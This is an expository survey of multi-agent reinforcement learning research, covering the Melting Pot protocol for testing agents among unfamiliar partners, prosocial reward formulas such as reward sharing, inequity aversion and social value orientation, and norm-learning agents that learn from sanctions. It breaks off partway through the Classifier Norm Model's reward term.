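# How prosocial and norm-learning agents perform among unfamiliar groups

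## How agents are tested among strangers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent sees part of that world, picks an action and occasionally receives a numerical reward. Over millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting policy is a rule that turns what the agent has seen and done so far into probabilities for its next action. Because the other agents are part of each agent's surroundings, a change in one agent's policy alters the task for everyone else.

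Researchers test agents among strangers in games of pure competition, pure cooperation, or something in between, called mixed-motive games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed-motive games as settings where players' goals differ but don't rule each other out, so everyone could gain from cooperating, but selfishness or some other obstacle gets in the way. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic, where each self-driving car has an incentive to carry its own passenger as fast as possible, but the road jams if all the cars do only that.

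### Two kinds of social motive

Agents that learn only from their own rewards often do badly in mixed-motive games, so researchers have tried giving them a social motive. One way is a prosocial outcome reward, a training reward that depends on what other agents receive as well as what the agent itself receives. The simplest version is the reward-sharing agent, which trains on the group's average reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used inequity aversion, which reduces an agent's reward when it gets less than others, more than others, or both. A third, social value orientation, sets a target ratio between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others.

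The other way is to build a norm-learning agent, which infers what a group approves of and has a motive to act on what it inferred. It learns either from how the group's members behave or from their sanctions, which are acts that show approval or disapproval of another agent and benefit or harm that agent. Typically it learns a classifier that predicts which conduct the group will punish.

The two motives may produce much the same conduct in a familiar group, but they lead to different conduct when an agent joins a group with a different custom. An agent with an outcome motive keeps the same goal in every group, so it has a reason to change a wasteful custom. A norm-learning agent has a reason to keep that custom because it takes its goal partly from the group it has joined. A third position is that the variety of partners an agent met in training matters more than either motive.

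### Why training scores mislead

Agents that train together score higher partly because they adapt to one another. In *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, an eight-player game, two players who meet earn a reward of 1 if they have collected the same one of three colours and nothing otherwise. A population that has settled on red will score very well, and so will one that has settled on blue, but a player from the first will earn nothing when it meets a player from the second. Each player has learned a convention, one of several workable ways of acting together, which earns rewards because the rest of its population follows it too.

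Division of labour can hide the same weakness. Suppose one agent in a group has learned to do all the unpleasant work and the rest have learned to rely on it. The group does well in training, then fails as soon as a stranger takes the worker's place. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that, without a test on unfamiliar partners, researchers may mistake this growing fit between training partners for progress.

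Most earlier work on generalisation in reinforcement learning varied the physical environment, with new maps, lighting or obstacles. Tests of social generalisation keep the environment the same but change who the agent interacts with. This approach has since spread beyond agents trained from scratch. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that applied it to agents built on large language models, on the ground that existing benchmarks used either fixed partners or outright competition.

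### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind, is the standard test of this kind for reinforcement learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 tests. The 2022 revision has over 50 games and over 250 tests.

Testing starts from a substrate, which is the map, objects and rules that make up the physical part of a test world. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They may even let the agents see one another's rewards and observations during training, but not during the test. The trained agents being tested are called the focal population. The testers then add a background population of unfamiliar agents, which the focal agents meet only at test time. The substrate and background population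 together form a scenario, which researchers may not use for training.

The testers draw each focal player independently from the trained population, so a team cannot arrange in advance who will do which job. In the 2022 version, one agent can fill several places in the same episode (one full play of the game). Specialists therefore do poorly unless the population has several of each kind or its members can decide on roles as they play.

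Scenarios differ in which agents are the majority. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents, and the test is mostly whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar visitors. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority, and the test is often whether a newcomer can learn the prevailing convention and follow it. Some scenarios have equal numbers of both. Leibo and colleagues motivate the two modes with the example of a self-driving car maker that cannot know whether its cars will be rare on the road or make up most of the traffic. Their 2021 version also has a universalization mode, which has no strangers because copies of a single policy fill every place. This exposes specialists, as well as free riders, who have no one left to exploit.

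#### Where the strangers come from

The background agents, or bots, are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer first specifies the behaviour a bot should have. Producing that behaviour is easier than the task the focal agents face, because the designer can reward a bot directly for events inside the game, such as cleaning or zapping, while focal agents must work from pixels and the game's own rewards. Where a single reward cannot produce the behaviour, the designer trains a set of simple skills and joins them with a short script of the form "if this happens, do that". One bot made this way cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

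Bots also have to cope with focal agents they have never met, so designers usually train them alongside some "free" bots that follow the game's ordinary reward and are likely to resemble the agents under test. They then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject it if it does not do what they trained it to do.

The strangers in Melting Pot are designed, and many have one strong habit, such as never cleaning or always planting green. An agent that copes with them has shown that it can handle some clear-cut kinds of unfamiliar behavior, but this does not show that it could join every group.

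#### Keeping score

The main measure is the focal return, the average reward of the focal agents in a scenario. For a substrate $\mathcal{M}$ with $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal,

$$\bar R(f \mid \mathcal{M}, c, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $f$ is the focal population, $g$ is the background population, $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$ over an episode, and $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if not. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over which policies the testers draw and over chance events in the game. If three focal agents collect 30, 60 and 90 apples while four background agents collect 10 each, the focal return is 60, because only the focal agents' rewards are averaged.

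Raw returns mean little across games with different rewards, so the testers rescale them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{return} - \text{worst return}}{\text{best return} - \text{worst return}}$$

Scores run from 0 for the worst return to 1 for the best. The worst return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best usually comes from an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained for up to a billion steps on the test scenario, which the other agents are not allowed to train on. A score of 0.5 therefore usually means a return halfway between those of the random agent and the exploiter.

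These anchors can be misleading. Exploiters, which set the ceiling, pursue only their own reward, so they can score poorly in games that need cooperation. In one *Clean Up* scenario, where the focal agents must keep a public good going despite three free riders, Agapiou and colleagues found that the exploiter did no better than random. Such a low ceiling makes ordinary agents look better than they are. In *Coins*, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player, the floor is too low. Random play does so much damage that every trained agent scores well by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. For the 2023 Melting Pot Contest, Trivedi and colleagues instead scaled scores from the worst to the best of the 2022 baseline results, so a score above 1 means that an entry beat the best baseline.

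More seriously, focal return ignores what happens to the strangers. The protocol therefore includes a second measure, background return, which is the average reward of the background agents. If it falls when the focal agents arrive, they are making the group they joined worse off, and may be doing well because of it. Leibo and colleagues also computed how evenly the background agents' rewards were distributed. They left resident-mode scenarios out of both calculations because these contain too few background players for a steady average. In the 2023 contest, teams with high focal returns often left background agents with low returns. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest data in *Beyond the high score* and found that some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating than higher-scoring ones.

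### Zero-shot tests and continued learning

Melting Pot tests are zero-shot, meaning that the agents get no further training on the new situation. No network's weights change during a test. The evaluators add up rewards to compute the score, but no learning rule uses them, and the agent's policy takes in only its own past observations and actions.

Both kinds of social motive act on an agent through the training reward, so they stop acting on it at test time. An inequity-averse agent that earns far more than a group of strangers incurs no penalty for it during the test. Any restraint it shows was learned in training, and will be useful only if the new situation resembles the ones in which it learned that restraint. The agents that Hughes and colleagues trained could also observe a running total of every player's recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. A policy that came to depend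 on this information would not have it in a Melting Pot scenario.

An agent can adjust to strangers only through its memory within the episode. The benchmark agents have a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from step to step. An agent can therefore detect that nobody else is cleaning and change its behavior from then on, if training gave it the chance to learn that response. Adjusting over longer periods is probably harder to learn, because Agapiou and colleagues cut their training data into stretches of 100 steps, while some bots in *Clean Up* change their behavior only every 200 steps.

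If a norm-learning agent learns a group's norms by updating its classifier as sanctions come in, a zero-shot test prevents those updates and so disables the ability that sets the agent apart. The agent can show that ability only if it can infer the norms using its memory, or if the experimenters let it keep learning.

Other experiments let agents keep updating their weights from reward after they enter a new group or a changed situation, and measure how fast they adapt and where they settle. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied conventions this way in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. Their agents learn by habit, slowly revising how much each action is worth. The researchers compare them with David Hume's two rowers, who find a common stroke by practice and must practise again if the wind changes. Given enough experience,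 the agents did form conventions and switch between them. This is little evidence of how they would behave in their first minutes in a group with different conventions. Likewise, an agent that fails a zero-shot test, which allows no further learning, might still have adapted with more experience.

### Clean Up

*Clean Up* is a public-good game, in which someone must give up reward to produce a benefit that everyone shares. Hughes and colleagues introduced it with five players, and the Melting Pot version has seven. Players earn 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution steadily builds up in a river some distance away, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. Any player can clean the river with a short-range beam, but must leave the orchard to do so and collects no apples while away. Players can also "zap" each other with a second beam, which imposed a fine in the original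 game and in Melting Pot removes the target from play for 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

A documentation page for a port of the Melting Pot version, *Clean Up*, lists the default settings. Apples grow at their maximum rate of 0.05 when the river is clean and stop growing when pollution reaches 0.4 of the river. After the first 50 steps, a clean patch of river turns dirty with probability 0.5 on each step. Someone must therefore keep cleaning, and each player would rather someone else did it. Apples grow best with two players cleaning at once, and a third is usually wasting time that could go into picking apples.

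How focal agents should act depends heavily on which bots they are grouped with. If the bots clean constantly and seldom eat, focal agents do best by eating. If three bots never clean, the four focal agents grouped with them have to do all the cleaning. If the bots take turns, the focal agents should clean while the bots eat. Reciprocator bots start cleaning only once two or three players are already cleaning, so the focal agents must go first. An agent with a fixed habit of cleaning or eating will act wrongly in some of these groups, even if that habit worked well in training.

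### Allelopathic Harvest

*Allelopathic Harvest* is about choosing among conventions when tastes conflict. In the 2022 Melting Pot version, sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, which start evenly divided among red, green and blue. By default, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Players can also replant unripe berries in a different colour, which earns no immediate reward.

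Berries ripen faster when more of the field has their colour. On each step an unripe berry ripens with probability

$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6} \times b$$

where $b$ is the number of plants of that colour on the whole map. At the start $b$ is 116 for each colour, so $p$ is 0.00058. If the whole field were one colour, $b$ would be 348 and $p$ would be 0.00174, three times as high. To get there the group must replant 232 plants, or about fifteen per player if everyone joins in.

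In a field that has gone entirely red, a player who likes green earns only 1 per berry, compared with an average of 1.33 from eating whatever colours it finds in the mixed field. But the red field has three times as many berries, so with equal shares this player earns 2.25 times as much as it did before the replanting, and a player who likes red earns 4.5 times as much. Everyone gains from a convention of planting one colour, but the two groups disagree about which. Each player would also rather eat while others plant, which creates a free-rider problem.

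Players can partly tell how others have behaved from the colour of their avatars. An avatar takes on the colour it last planted, and may turn white when the player eats. Players can also punish one another by zapping. A first zap freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If the player is zapped again within 50 steps, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points, the value of five favourite berries. Episodes last 2,000 steps.

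The original game of Köster and colleagues was larger, with 24 players and five colours. They separate taste, what a player would choose if the others did not matter, from convention, which can be seen when players plant a colour that their taste alone would not predict. Taste and convention conflict in one Melting Pot scenario, where four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The four are too few to turn the field red, and if they keep trying they only slow the ripening for everyone, including themselves. They do best by helping to plant green. In a companion scenario the twelve bots plant red, and the same four agents can follow their taste, so a good score there is not evidence that they noticed what the others were doing.

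## The case for rewarding good outcomes

The case for prosocial outcome rewards is that members of any group are better off with more reward, even though groups differ in how they divide work and share what it produces. A reward based on how others fare can be defined without specifying rivers, berry colours or whose turn it is to clean. An agent that has learned to act on it should clean where cleaning helps, take less where others would otherwise go short, and plant whichever colour serves the group best.

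The reward stops at test time, so training has to produce a policy that detects what benefits others and does it, even in unfamiliar groups. The likelihood of this depends partly on the form of the reward, because the three main forms favour different outcomes.

### Sharing rewards

Reward sharing adds part of everyone else's reward to an agent's own. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, write the training reward of agent $i$ in a group of $n$ as

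$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward that the game gives agent $i$, and $s$ is the share of it that the agent keeps. The agent splits the rest equally among the other players, who do the same with their own rewards. An agent with $s = 1$ is selfish. With $n$ players, the formula becomes the group's average reward at $s = 1/n$, which Leibo and colleagues used to train the reward-sharing agents of Melting Pot.

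Suppose one agent in a group of three has recently earned 10 and the other two have earned 4 each. Under full sharing, all three train on the average, $(10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6$. The average would also be 6 if each had earned 6, so a reward-sharing agent has a reason to raise the total but none to even out individual earnings.

Agents can keep a good deal of self-interest and still cooperate. Willis and colleagues trained groups of seven selfish agents, then gradually lowered $s$, the share of its own reward that each agent kept. They looked for the largest value at which the group did about as well as it could. In *Commons Harvest*, where apples stop growing back in any patch that the players pick bare, the group's total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29%. In *Clean Up*, the largest such value was about 25%, which gives an agent's own reward twice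 the weight of any one other player's. Full sharing among seven players would mean keeping only 14%. In one recorded *Clean Up* group, an agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and was rewarded only through its share of what the others picked.

Full sharing also makes learning harder. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent gets little information about what its own actions contributed, and some agents learn to do nothing useful, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as groups grow. They also warn that agents trained on a group reward overfit to the particular partners who helped produce it, which matters more among strangers. Partial sharing may ease the lazy agent problem. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups without lowering $s$ in steps, the groups did best at the values of 29% and 25%,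 not at full sharing.

### Penalising inequity

Inequity aversion comes from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 for games with a single round. In a game of 1,000 steps, players seldom earn at the same moment, and a step-by-step comparison would make whoever had just eaten an apple look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

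Here $r_i^t$ is what player $i$ earns at step $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers between 0 and 1 whose product sets how slowly old rewards fade. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a fading factor of 0.975 for a similar purpose. With that factor, a smoothed reward of 10 corresponds to about one apple every four steps, and a smoothed reward of 4 to about one every ten.

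The agent then trains on its own reward minus two penalties:

$$u_i = r_i - \alpha B_i - \beta A_i$$

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\max(0,\,e_j - e_i) \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\max(0,\,e_i - e_j)$$

$N$ is the number of players, and all quantities are from the same step. $B_i$ is how far agent $i$ is behind the other players on average, counting zero for each player it is not behind. $A_i$ is likewise how far it is ahead of them on average, counting zero for each player it is not ahead of.

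The weight $\alpha$ applies to being behind others and $\beta$ to being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call these simple models of envy and guilt.

Suppose the 10, 4 and 4 in the group of three are now smoothed rewards. The leading agent is 6 ahead of each of the $N - 1 = 2$ others, an average gap of 6, so with $\beta = 0.05$ its penalty is 0.3. If it picks an apple worth 1 on that step, its reward after the penalty is 0.7. Each of the other two is 6 behind the leader and level with the third agent, an average gap of 3, so with $\alpha = 5$ its penalty is 15.

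Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these weights, and the penalties recur on every step for as long as the gap lasts. In their games, a player can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another player 50. An agent that loses 15 a step by being behind therefore gains a lot by fining the leader. The weights give agents a reason to punish when they are behind and to hold back or help when they are ahead.

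### Setting a target angle

Social value orientation comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turn the balance between an agent's reward and everyone else's into an angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players, and both quantities are smoothed over time. The agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and trains on

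$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\right|$$

where $w$ sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° means that only the agent's own reward should be large, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means that everything should go to others.

For the leading agent in the group of three, the angle is $\arctan(4/10)$, or about 22°. If its target is 45°, the gap is about 23° and the penalty is $w$ times the gap. It can close the gap by helping the others or by earning less itself.

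The table applies all three measures to the leading agent when the group's rewards change.

| Smoothed rewards | Group average | Penalty for being ahead ($\beta = 0.05$) | Reward angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 22° |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 45° |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 45° |
| 100, 40, 40 | 60 | 3 | 22° |

Only the group average distinguishes a group where everyone has 6 from one where everyone has 4. Inequity aversion and a 45° target are both fully satisfied when everyone is equally poor, so the agent's own reward from the game is its only reason to avoid that outcome. An agent with either motive can therefore make a group fairer without making anyone better off.

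### What the 2018 and 2020 studies found

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in *Cleanup*, the original version of *Clean Up*, and in *Harvest*, an apple-picking game like *Commons Harvest*. In *Cleanup*, the river starts out so dirty that no apples grow until an agent cleans it. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game.

Each kind of inequity aversion worked well in only one of the games. In *Cleanup*, when groups of five agents were averse to being ahead, two members came to clean regularly and the group's reward was high. Aversion to being behind did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In *Harvest*, aversion to being ahead brought only a small improvement. A single agent averse to being behind could keep the apples growing by fining players who picked too many, but the group lost much of its reward to fines.

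Inequity penalties seem to work largely because they come early. The damage from picking too many apples appears long after the act, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to connect the two. An inequity penalty arrives as soon as one player earns more than the others. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

Hughes and colleagues also give a simple model of why aversion to being ahead can sustain cooperation. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn $c$ and defectors earn a larger amount $d$, and that $x$ of the $N$ players in a large group cooperate. The average reward is then $d - (d-c)x/N$. If a defector loses $k$ times the amount by which it exceeds that average, it is left with

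$$d - k(d-c)\frac{x}{N}$$

This is less than $c$ when $x/N$ is greater than $1/k$. With $k = 2$, cooperation is worthwhile only if more than half the group already cooperates. An agent with this motive has a reason to cooperate in a cooperative group but little reason to start cooperating in a selfish one. The motive therefore depends more on how the group behaves than the general case for outcome rewards suggests.

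Further experiments put two agents in separate rooms with unequal supplies of apples. Agents averse to being ahead often pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to the other room, although this could only reduce their reward. Agents averse to being behind levelled down, as the formula permits, by pressing a button that destroyed the richer player's apples, although they gained nothing from doing so.

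McKee and colleagues worked with larger populations. They trained 30 agents together, drawing five at a time to play either *Cleanup* or *HarvestPatch*, in which a patch of apples is lost for good once players have picked it bare. For each game they trained four populations with a target of 0°, four with 45° and four with 90°. The average group returns were:

| Target angle | *HarvestPatch* | *Cleanup* |
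|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| 45° (equal) | 666 | 1 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |

Agents that aimed for equal rewards did only slightly better than selfish ones. In *HarvestPatch* their rewards were almost perfectly equal, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but small. The altruistic populations produced far more but divided it unequally, with equality scores of 0.29 and 0.41, because most members worked to benefit others while a few specialised in collecting the apples. Populations with a mixture of targets largely avoided this division of roles.

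McKee and colleagues then looked at individual agents in one such mixed population for each game. In *Cleanup*, agents with higher target angles cleaned more of the river and more often went to clean it while apples were still in view. In *HarvestPatch*, agents with higher target angles more often left the last apple in a patch unpicked and kept further away from other players. This is good evidence that one motive can produce whatever behavior a game requires, at least when the agent has trained in that game.

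The best form of the motive may still vary from game to game. Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to find how an agent's training reward should depend on everyone's earnings, selecting the versions that brought the whole group the most reward. In *Cleanup*, it was enough to reward agents when other players earned rewards, but *Harvest* seemed to need a more complex rule. A designer who chooses one formula in advance may therefore choose the wrong one for a new game.

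Neither study tested agents with unfamiliar partners in these games. Hughes and colleagues (2018) measured the performance of groups of five agents that had trained together. McKee and colleagues (2020) changed each agent's partners from episode to episode, but always drew them from the population it had trained with. Both studies show that outcome rewards can solve a dilemma for agents that have learned together, but that result is too weak to establish the case for these rewards.

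### Meeting human strangers

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) later tested agents with strangers. The agents learned *Coins* by self-play, in which an agent plays against itself, and then played with 501 people across three studies. Players gain 1 for each coin they take and lose 2 for each coin of their own colour that the other player takes. Agents with a target of 0° learned to take every coin, while those with a target of 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones.

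In the first two studies, each person played with all four agents for money and preferred both prosocial (45°) agents to both selfish ones, even when the prosocial agent was clumsy and the selfish one skilful. In the third study, each person played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The warmer they had rated the agent, the more likely they were to keep playing with it.

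These agents had never met a human player and received no reward for the humans' success during the test, so the restraint they had learned carried over to strangers, although some people took advantage of it. Carrying restraint over is easy in *Coins*, however, because leaving a player's coins alone benefits that player whoever it is and whatever it does. In a game like *Allelopathic Harvest*, an agent can help only if it first works out what the others are doing.

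Melting Pot offers wider evidence that reward sharing benefits strangers. Leibo and colleagues found that background agents earned more on average alongside reward-sharing agents than alongside selfish ones trained with the same algorithm. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games in which the reward-sharing agents had not learned the task, so training them to share rewards did little for their partners.

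### When players have unequal opportunities

Comparing rewards makes sense if everyone can earn the same amount, but Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness over Equality* that it can mislead when they cannot. In one example, two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. The second has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to that prisoner's sentence whatever happens. If the second betrays a silent partner, the betrayer gets five years and the victim three, so judging by raw outcomes would mean that the victim is better off and owes the betrayer something.

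Demir and colleagues built the same problem into *Coins* and *Harvest*. In one version of *Harvest*, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind even when everyone behaved equally well, and two rewards meant to encourage cooperation led agents away from it. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With a target angle of 45°, the low earners learned to zap the high earners in particular, because removing them from play narrowed the gap.

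Their main correction compares each agent with its own past instead of comparing raw amounts:

$$q_i = \frac{e_i - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the agent's current smoothed reward, and $L_i$ and $H_i$ are its lowest and highest so far. Suppose the leading agent's smoothed reward in the group of three has ranged from 0 to 20 and the others' from 0 to 8. Rewards of 10, 4 and 4 then all become 0.5, so the inequity penalty is zero and the angle is 45°. Applying the same idea to the prisoners gives the betrayer a score of 1 and the victim 0.

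Demir and colleagues also gave each type of agent its own weight on the social part of the reward, usually higher for agents with an advantage, and let agents estimate one another's rewards locally. With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in the unequal version of *Coins* learned to collect only their own coins, and learned it faster than with the old formula. In *Harvest*, low earners became active again under inequity aversion, and under the target angle they stopped singling out high earners. The changes also helped when agents differed in ability, such as when half of them could zap over a wider area.

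The correction has its own drawbacks. The researchers set the weights for each type by hand, which requires knowing in advance who has the advantage. The scale comes from an agent's own history, so an agent that others have always kept poor can seem to be doing well by its low standard, and a newcomer has little history from which to set a scale. Demir and colleagues trained and tested their agents together, so they did not examine how the correction works with strangers.

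### Doing without other players' rewards

All of these formulas require other players' rewards as input, which people and unfamiliar agents do not publish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed perfect knowledge that real systems seldom have. Hughes and colleagues mention privacy as a reason not to train on a group reward, but their own inequity aversion formula requires each player's reward separately, while a group average requires only the total.

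One reply is that agents need to know other players' rewards only during training. In a simulation, the designer can read every player's reward, and the trained policy can then work without that information, as it did when the *Coins* agents met people. This answers the objection for agents that stop learning before they meet strangers, as long as they don't rely on seeing others' rewards. An agent that must keep learning among strangers would still be unable to compute its social reward.

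Demir and colleagues partly remove the need for full information by using local estimates. Each agent learns the current score of any agent it can see. For an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. This did about as well as giving every agent full information, but it still requires the others to report their scores and pass on what they know, and strangers might refuse or give false reports.

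Another approach replaces the other player's reward with something easier to observe. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to give another agent, the leader, as many options as possible. The idea is that being able to reach many future states is useful for almost any goal. One version counts the states the leader could reach within a set number of steps. A simpler version measures how open the leader's next move is:

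$$IC(s) = -\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid s)\log \pi_L(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_L(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the leader takes action $a$ in state $s$. The measure is high when several moves are about equally likely and low when the leader has only one sensible move.

In a foraging game where two agents had to approach an apple together, this helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because the leader's options change at every step, while it is caught only occasionally. But in both games the researchers calculated the leader's options directly from its policy, and a stranger would reveal neither its policy nor its reward. Outside a simulation, a helper would have to estimate the leader's options by watching it.

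Having more options also doesn't always help the other agent. In a small maze, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, where few moves are available. A helper that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, so the leader couldn't reach the apple. When it looked further ahead, it stayed out of the way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) targets this weakness with a related objective, meant to increase a person's ability to reach the states they want, not just any states. Agents trained on this objective could assist in a cooking game and an obstacle-avoidance task without a model of the person's reward.

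Being able to tell how others are faring would still not be enough to make an agent help them. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) tested simple agents that learned to keep an internal state in balance and could share food with a partner. Agents that could only perceive the partner's need did not reliably share. Agents did share when the partner's state affected their own, and they shared more selectively when they could also perceive that state. The agents had direct access to their partners' internal states, but the paper suggests that future agents might infer those states from visible emotional behaviour.

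## The case for learning what a group approves of

People seldom report how well they are doing, but they often show what they think of how others behave. When a driver honks at a car that has cut in, anyone who hears it gets a clue to local driving customs. Researchers build norm-learning agents to use such clues. Expectations differ between groups, and a newcomer cannot know them in advance, but it can observe sanctions, such as honking, without access to anyone's reward.

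Much of what groups expect has little to do with anyone's welfare. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, stress that groups classify almost every act as acceptable or not, that these judgments change quickly and vary from group to group, and that many concern arbitrary matters such as dress or greetings. An agent that aims only at good outcomes has no reason to take its shoes off at the door until it learns that its hosts object to shoes indoors. Even when material outcomes are at stake, they do not always determine what a group expects. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, an all-red field and an all-green field are equally good for the group as a whole, so a newcomer has to find out which one the group has adopted.

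In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) argue that designers may keep their agents' rewards private because they want to change a reward without disturbing everyone else's agents, or because the reward is a trade secret or draws on users' personal data. People cannot publish their rewards, but they can show disapproval by honking or leaving a one-star review, and a machine can receive such sanctions from both people and other machines. If these sanctions went into a shared database, a car from another city could use it to adapt to local customs.

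*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats informing people other than the target as a central function of sanctions, since everyone who sees a sanction, or hears about it later, learns something about what the group accepts. A standard reinforcement-learning agent makes little use of this information, because it learns from its own rewards, and sanctions against other agents don't affect those. An earlier paper on the same theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), defines behaviour among strangers as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it. By that definition, an agent that can predict a group's sanctions knows its norms.

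### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky and colleagues introduced the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), a reinforcement-learning agent that learns from other agents' sanctions as well as its own rewards. One neural network, the classifier, predicts what the group would punish, and a separate one, the policy, chooses the agent's actions.

#### What counts as a sanction

A sanctioning opportunity arises when one agent could punish another with its next action. In the researchers' games, agents punish each other with a zapping beam that reaches three squares ahead and is three squares wide, so an opportunity arises when the other agent is within range and the beam has recharged. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.

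Approval here means only the absence of punishment. A driver who stays silent behind a reckless car counts as approving of the driving, even if they were looking elsewhere. Every zap counts as disapproval, although agents also zap rivals to reach a berry first. The classifier learns from all of these events, with no information about which ones expressed a judgment.

#### The public record

After each step, every agent receives a record of all the sanctioning opportunities that just occurred, including those outside its view. Each entry has the form $(i, j, c, z)$, where agent $i$ had the chance to punish agent $j$, the context $c$ is what agent $i$ could see just before deciding, and $z$ is 1 if agent $i$ fired and 0 if it did not.

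In these games a single image is enough context, because avatars change colour according to what they have recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face. An observer can disapprove of the cookie theft without having seen it.

The record contains images from other agents' points of view, but no rewards. In traffic, each car would have to upload its camera footage whenever it could have honked. Companies that refuse to publish their cars' rewards might refuse to share that footage too.

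#### Training the classifier

The classifier takes a context and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimate $\Psi_\phi(c)$ that the group would punish in that context. Here $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts these to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far a set of yes-or-no predictions falls from what happened:

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\Big[-z\log \Psi_\phi(c) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi_\phi(c)\big)\Big]$$

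$M$ is the number of sanctioning opportunities. Suppose the classifier returns 0.8 for an image of a grey avatar. This entry adds $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22, to the sum if the agent fired, and $-\log 0.2$, about 1.61, if it did not. The loss is small when the estimates match what the group did.

Most opportunities pass without a zap, so a classifier that always predicted "no zap" would be right most of the time. To prevent this, the researchers sample 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps from each batch of experience and give the two samples equal weight in total. As a result, a well-trained classifier returns more than 0.5 for any context in which the group zaps more often than it does on average. Suppose agents fire at 2% of all opportunities, but at 6% of those where the target is grey. The ideal estimate for a grey target is then

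$$\frac{0.06/0.02}{0.06/0.02 + 0.94/0.98} \approx 0.76$$

The classifier marks grey avatars as agents to punish, even though the group spares them 94% of the time. It converts the group's weak tendency to punish them into a definite label.

#### The motive to punish as the group would

The agent trains on its reward from the game plus an extra term:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi_\phi \ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi_\phi < 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap}\end{cases}$$

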